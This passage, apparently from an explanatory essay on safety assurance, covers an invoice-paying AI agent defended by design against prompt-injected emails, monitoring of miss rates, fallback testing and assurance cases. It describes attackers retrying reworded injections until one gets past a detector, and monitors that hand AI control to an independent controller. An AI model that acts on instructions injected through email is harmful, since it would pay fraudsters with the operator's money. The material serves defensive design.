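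But the calculation treats the number of attacks as fixed, and attackers can choose it. If an attacker sends 60 differently worded versions and each has an independent 5% chance of getting past the detector, the chance that at least one does is 95%. A lower miss rate only raises the number of attempts required, and an attacker who has a copy of the detector can make those attempts in private. N therefore depends here on how much money is at stake, whereas for a warehouse it depends on how often people walk past.

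Protection by design replaces the learned predicate "this email is malicious" with exact ones. Before each payment, the software can check that the account number is in a ledger that only staff can change, and that the amount matches an approved order. Nothing written in an email can alter either record. If either check fails, the safe fallback is to hold the payment and ask a person, which at worst makes the payment late.

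The design should therefore be the main protection here. In the CaMeL experiments, an agent with this protection completed about one-twelfth fewer tasks than an undefended agent. Staff also have to approve every new supplier, which makes them part of the trusted base. A fraudster who writes with "our new bank details" can defeat the system if an employee enters them in the ledger, so the employee should first phone the supplier on a number already on file. A detector is still useful as a second layer, for example to warn the employee about a suspicious email. A false alarm then takes a moment of the employee's attention instead of blocking legitimate mail.

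The choice would change if the agent could only draft payments for a person to send, because a missed attack would do much less damage. It might also change if most payments went to new recipients, as they could at a travel agency. Employees who have to approve hundreds of payees a day will soon approve them without looking. The agency might do better with a low spending limit and a detector that picks out the few payments worth a careful check.

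The EU's high-risk rules probably wouldn't determine the architecture for a system that pays a company's invoices. *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists high-risk uses such as employment decisions, education, credit and critical infrastructure, but not paying invoices.

### After deployment

All the numbers in the risk calculation can change once a system is in use, as the detector's environment drifts, the fallback wears out and someone updates the software. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans for high-risk AI, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

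Misses are harder to monitor than false alarms because a missed case leaves no alert to review, so the operator needs a second way to find them. If the warehouse switched to a camera, it could keep the scanner running to record approaches, and an employee could watch the video of 1,000 approaches each month and count the people the camera missed. At the expected miss rate of 1 in 1,000, the employee would find an average of one miss a month.

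The operator should decide in advance how many misses will take the camera out of service, because someone who sets the threshold after seeing three misses will be tempted to explain them away. With a threshold of four in a month, chance alone would trigger a needless shutdown about once every four years. If the miss rate rose to 5 in 1,000, there would be a 73% chance of reaching that threshold within the first month. A threshold of two would be reached sooner, but it would also cause a needless shutdown in about one month out of four.

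Faster signals, such as a blocked lens or a sudden rise in the share of unfamiliar frames, can trigger the fallback within seconds. Each signal needs a written response, for example that the arm slows at one level and stops at another.

The fallback itself needs regular tests, because it can sit broken for weeks before anyone needs it. If the arm's skin breaks on average once in 10,000 hours and technicians test it every T hours, it is out of order for an average share of about

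T/(2 × 10,000)

of the time. With a test every 30 days, or 720 hours, that share is 3.6%, which already exceeds the 1 in 100 assumed for all failures. A daily test brings it down to 0.12%.

When a system changes, engineers need new evidence about whatever the change affects. If the arm gets a heavier gripper, they have to redo the stopping proof with the new braking figure, but the camera's miss rate still holds as long as the gripper doesn't block its view. If they retrain the camera's network, the proof still holds, but they have to repeat all 3,000 test approaches. For a driverless car, a software update can affect almost every kind of crash, and the published record pools many versions. Few companies drive enough miles to check a new version quickly against the human rate of serious-injury crashes. Waymo could do it in about a month, if no such crash happened, because its cars now drive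 about 15 million miles a month in their four oldest areas.

Outsiders often can't do this monitoring. IIHS points out that American law requires driverless-car companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates. IIHS's president, David Harkey, considers the current system inadequate for continuously monitoring a large expansion of driverless cars.

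The law also generally exempts high-risk systems that are on the EU market before the new rules apply, but a system loses this exemption if its design changes significantly. A company should therefore keep a record of what each version contained and which evidence supported it.

An assurance case is the natural place for that record. It starts from a main claim, such as "the arm will not injure anyone more than once in a million hours", and divides it into smaller claims until each has evidence of its own. Many engineers draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which links each claim to its evidence and assumptions. For the arm with the scanner, part of it might look like this:

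| Claim | Evidence | What reopens the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The arm stops in time once the scanner reports an object | Stopping proof, measured braking and reaction times | Heavier load, faster arm, worn brakes |
| The scanner reports everything that enters the zone | Manufacturer's failure rate, daily test | New scanner, dust, a shelf that blocks its view |
| Nobody approaches faster than 1.6 m/s | Site rule, scanner logs | Any faster approach in the logs |
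| The software that steers the arm can't disable the stop | Separate wiring, review of shared parts | Any change to the wiring or shared parts |

The table shows that the third claim is a weak point, because it depends on people obeying a rule and someone late for a shift may break it by running. The owner can enlarge the zone to allow for people moving at 3 m/s or put up a barrier.

Winther and Fredriksen show how much the length of this argument depends on the architecture. When a company adds AI to a plant that already has a verified, independent safety function, the safety case needs one new claim, that the AI and its monitor can't interfere with that function. Without an independent function, the company must support three claims: the monitor hands control to the plant's old controller before the plant becomes unsafe, that controller can then keep the plant safe, and neither the AI nor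 the monitor can make it fail. If safety depends on the AI's own judgement, the case must also cover the AI's training data, its measured error rates and the conditions in which those rates hold, and the company must renew that part every time it retrains the model.
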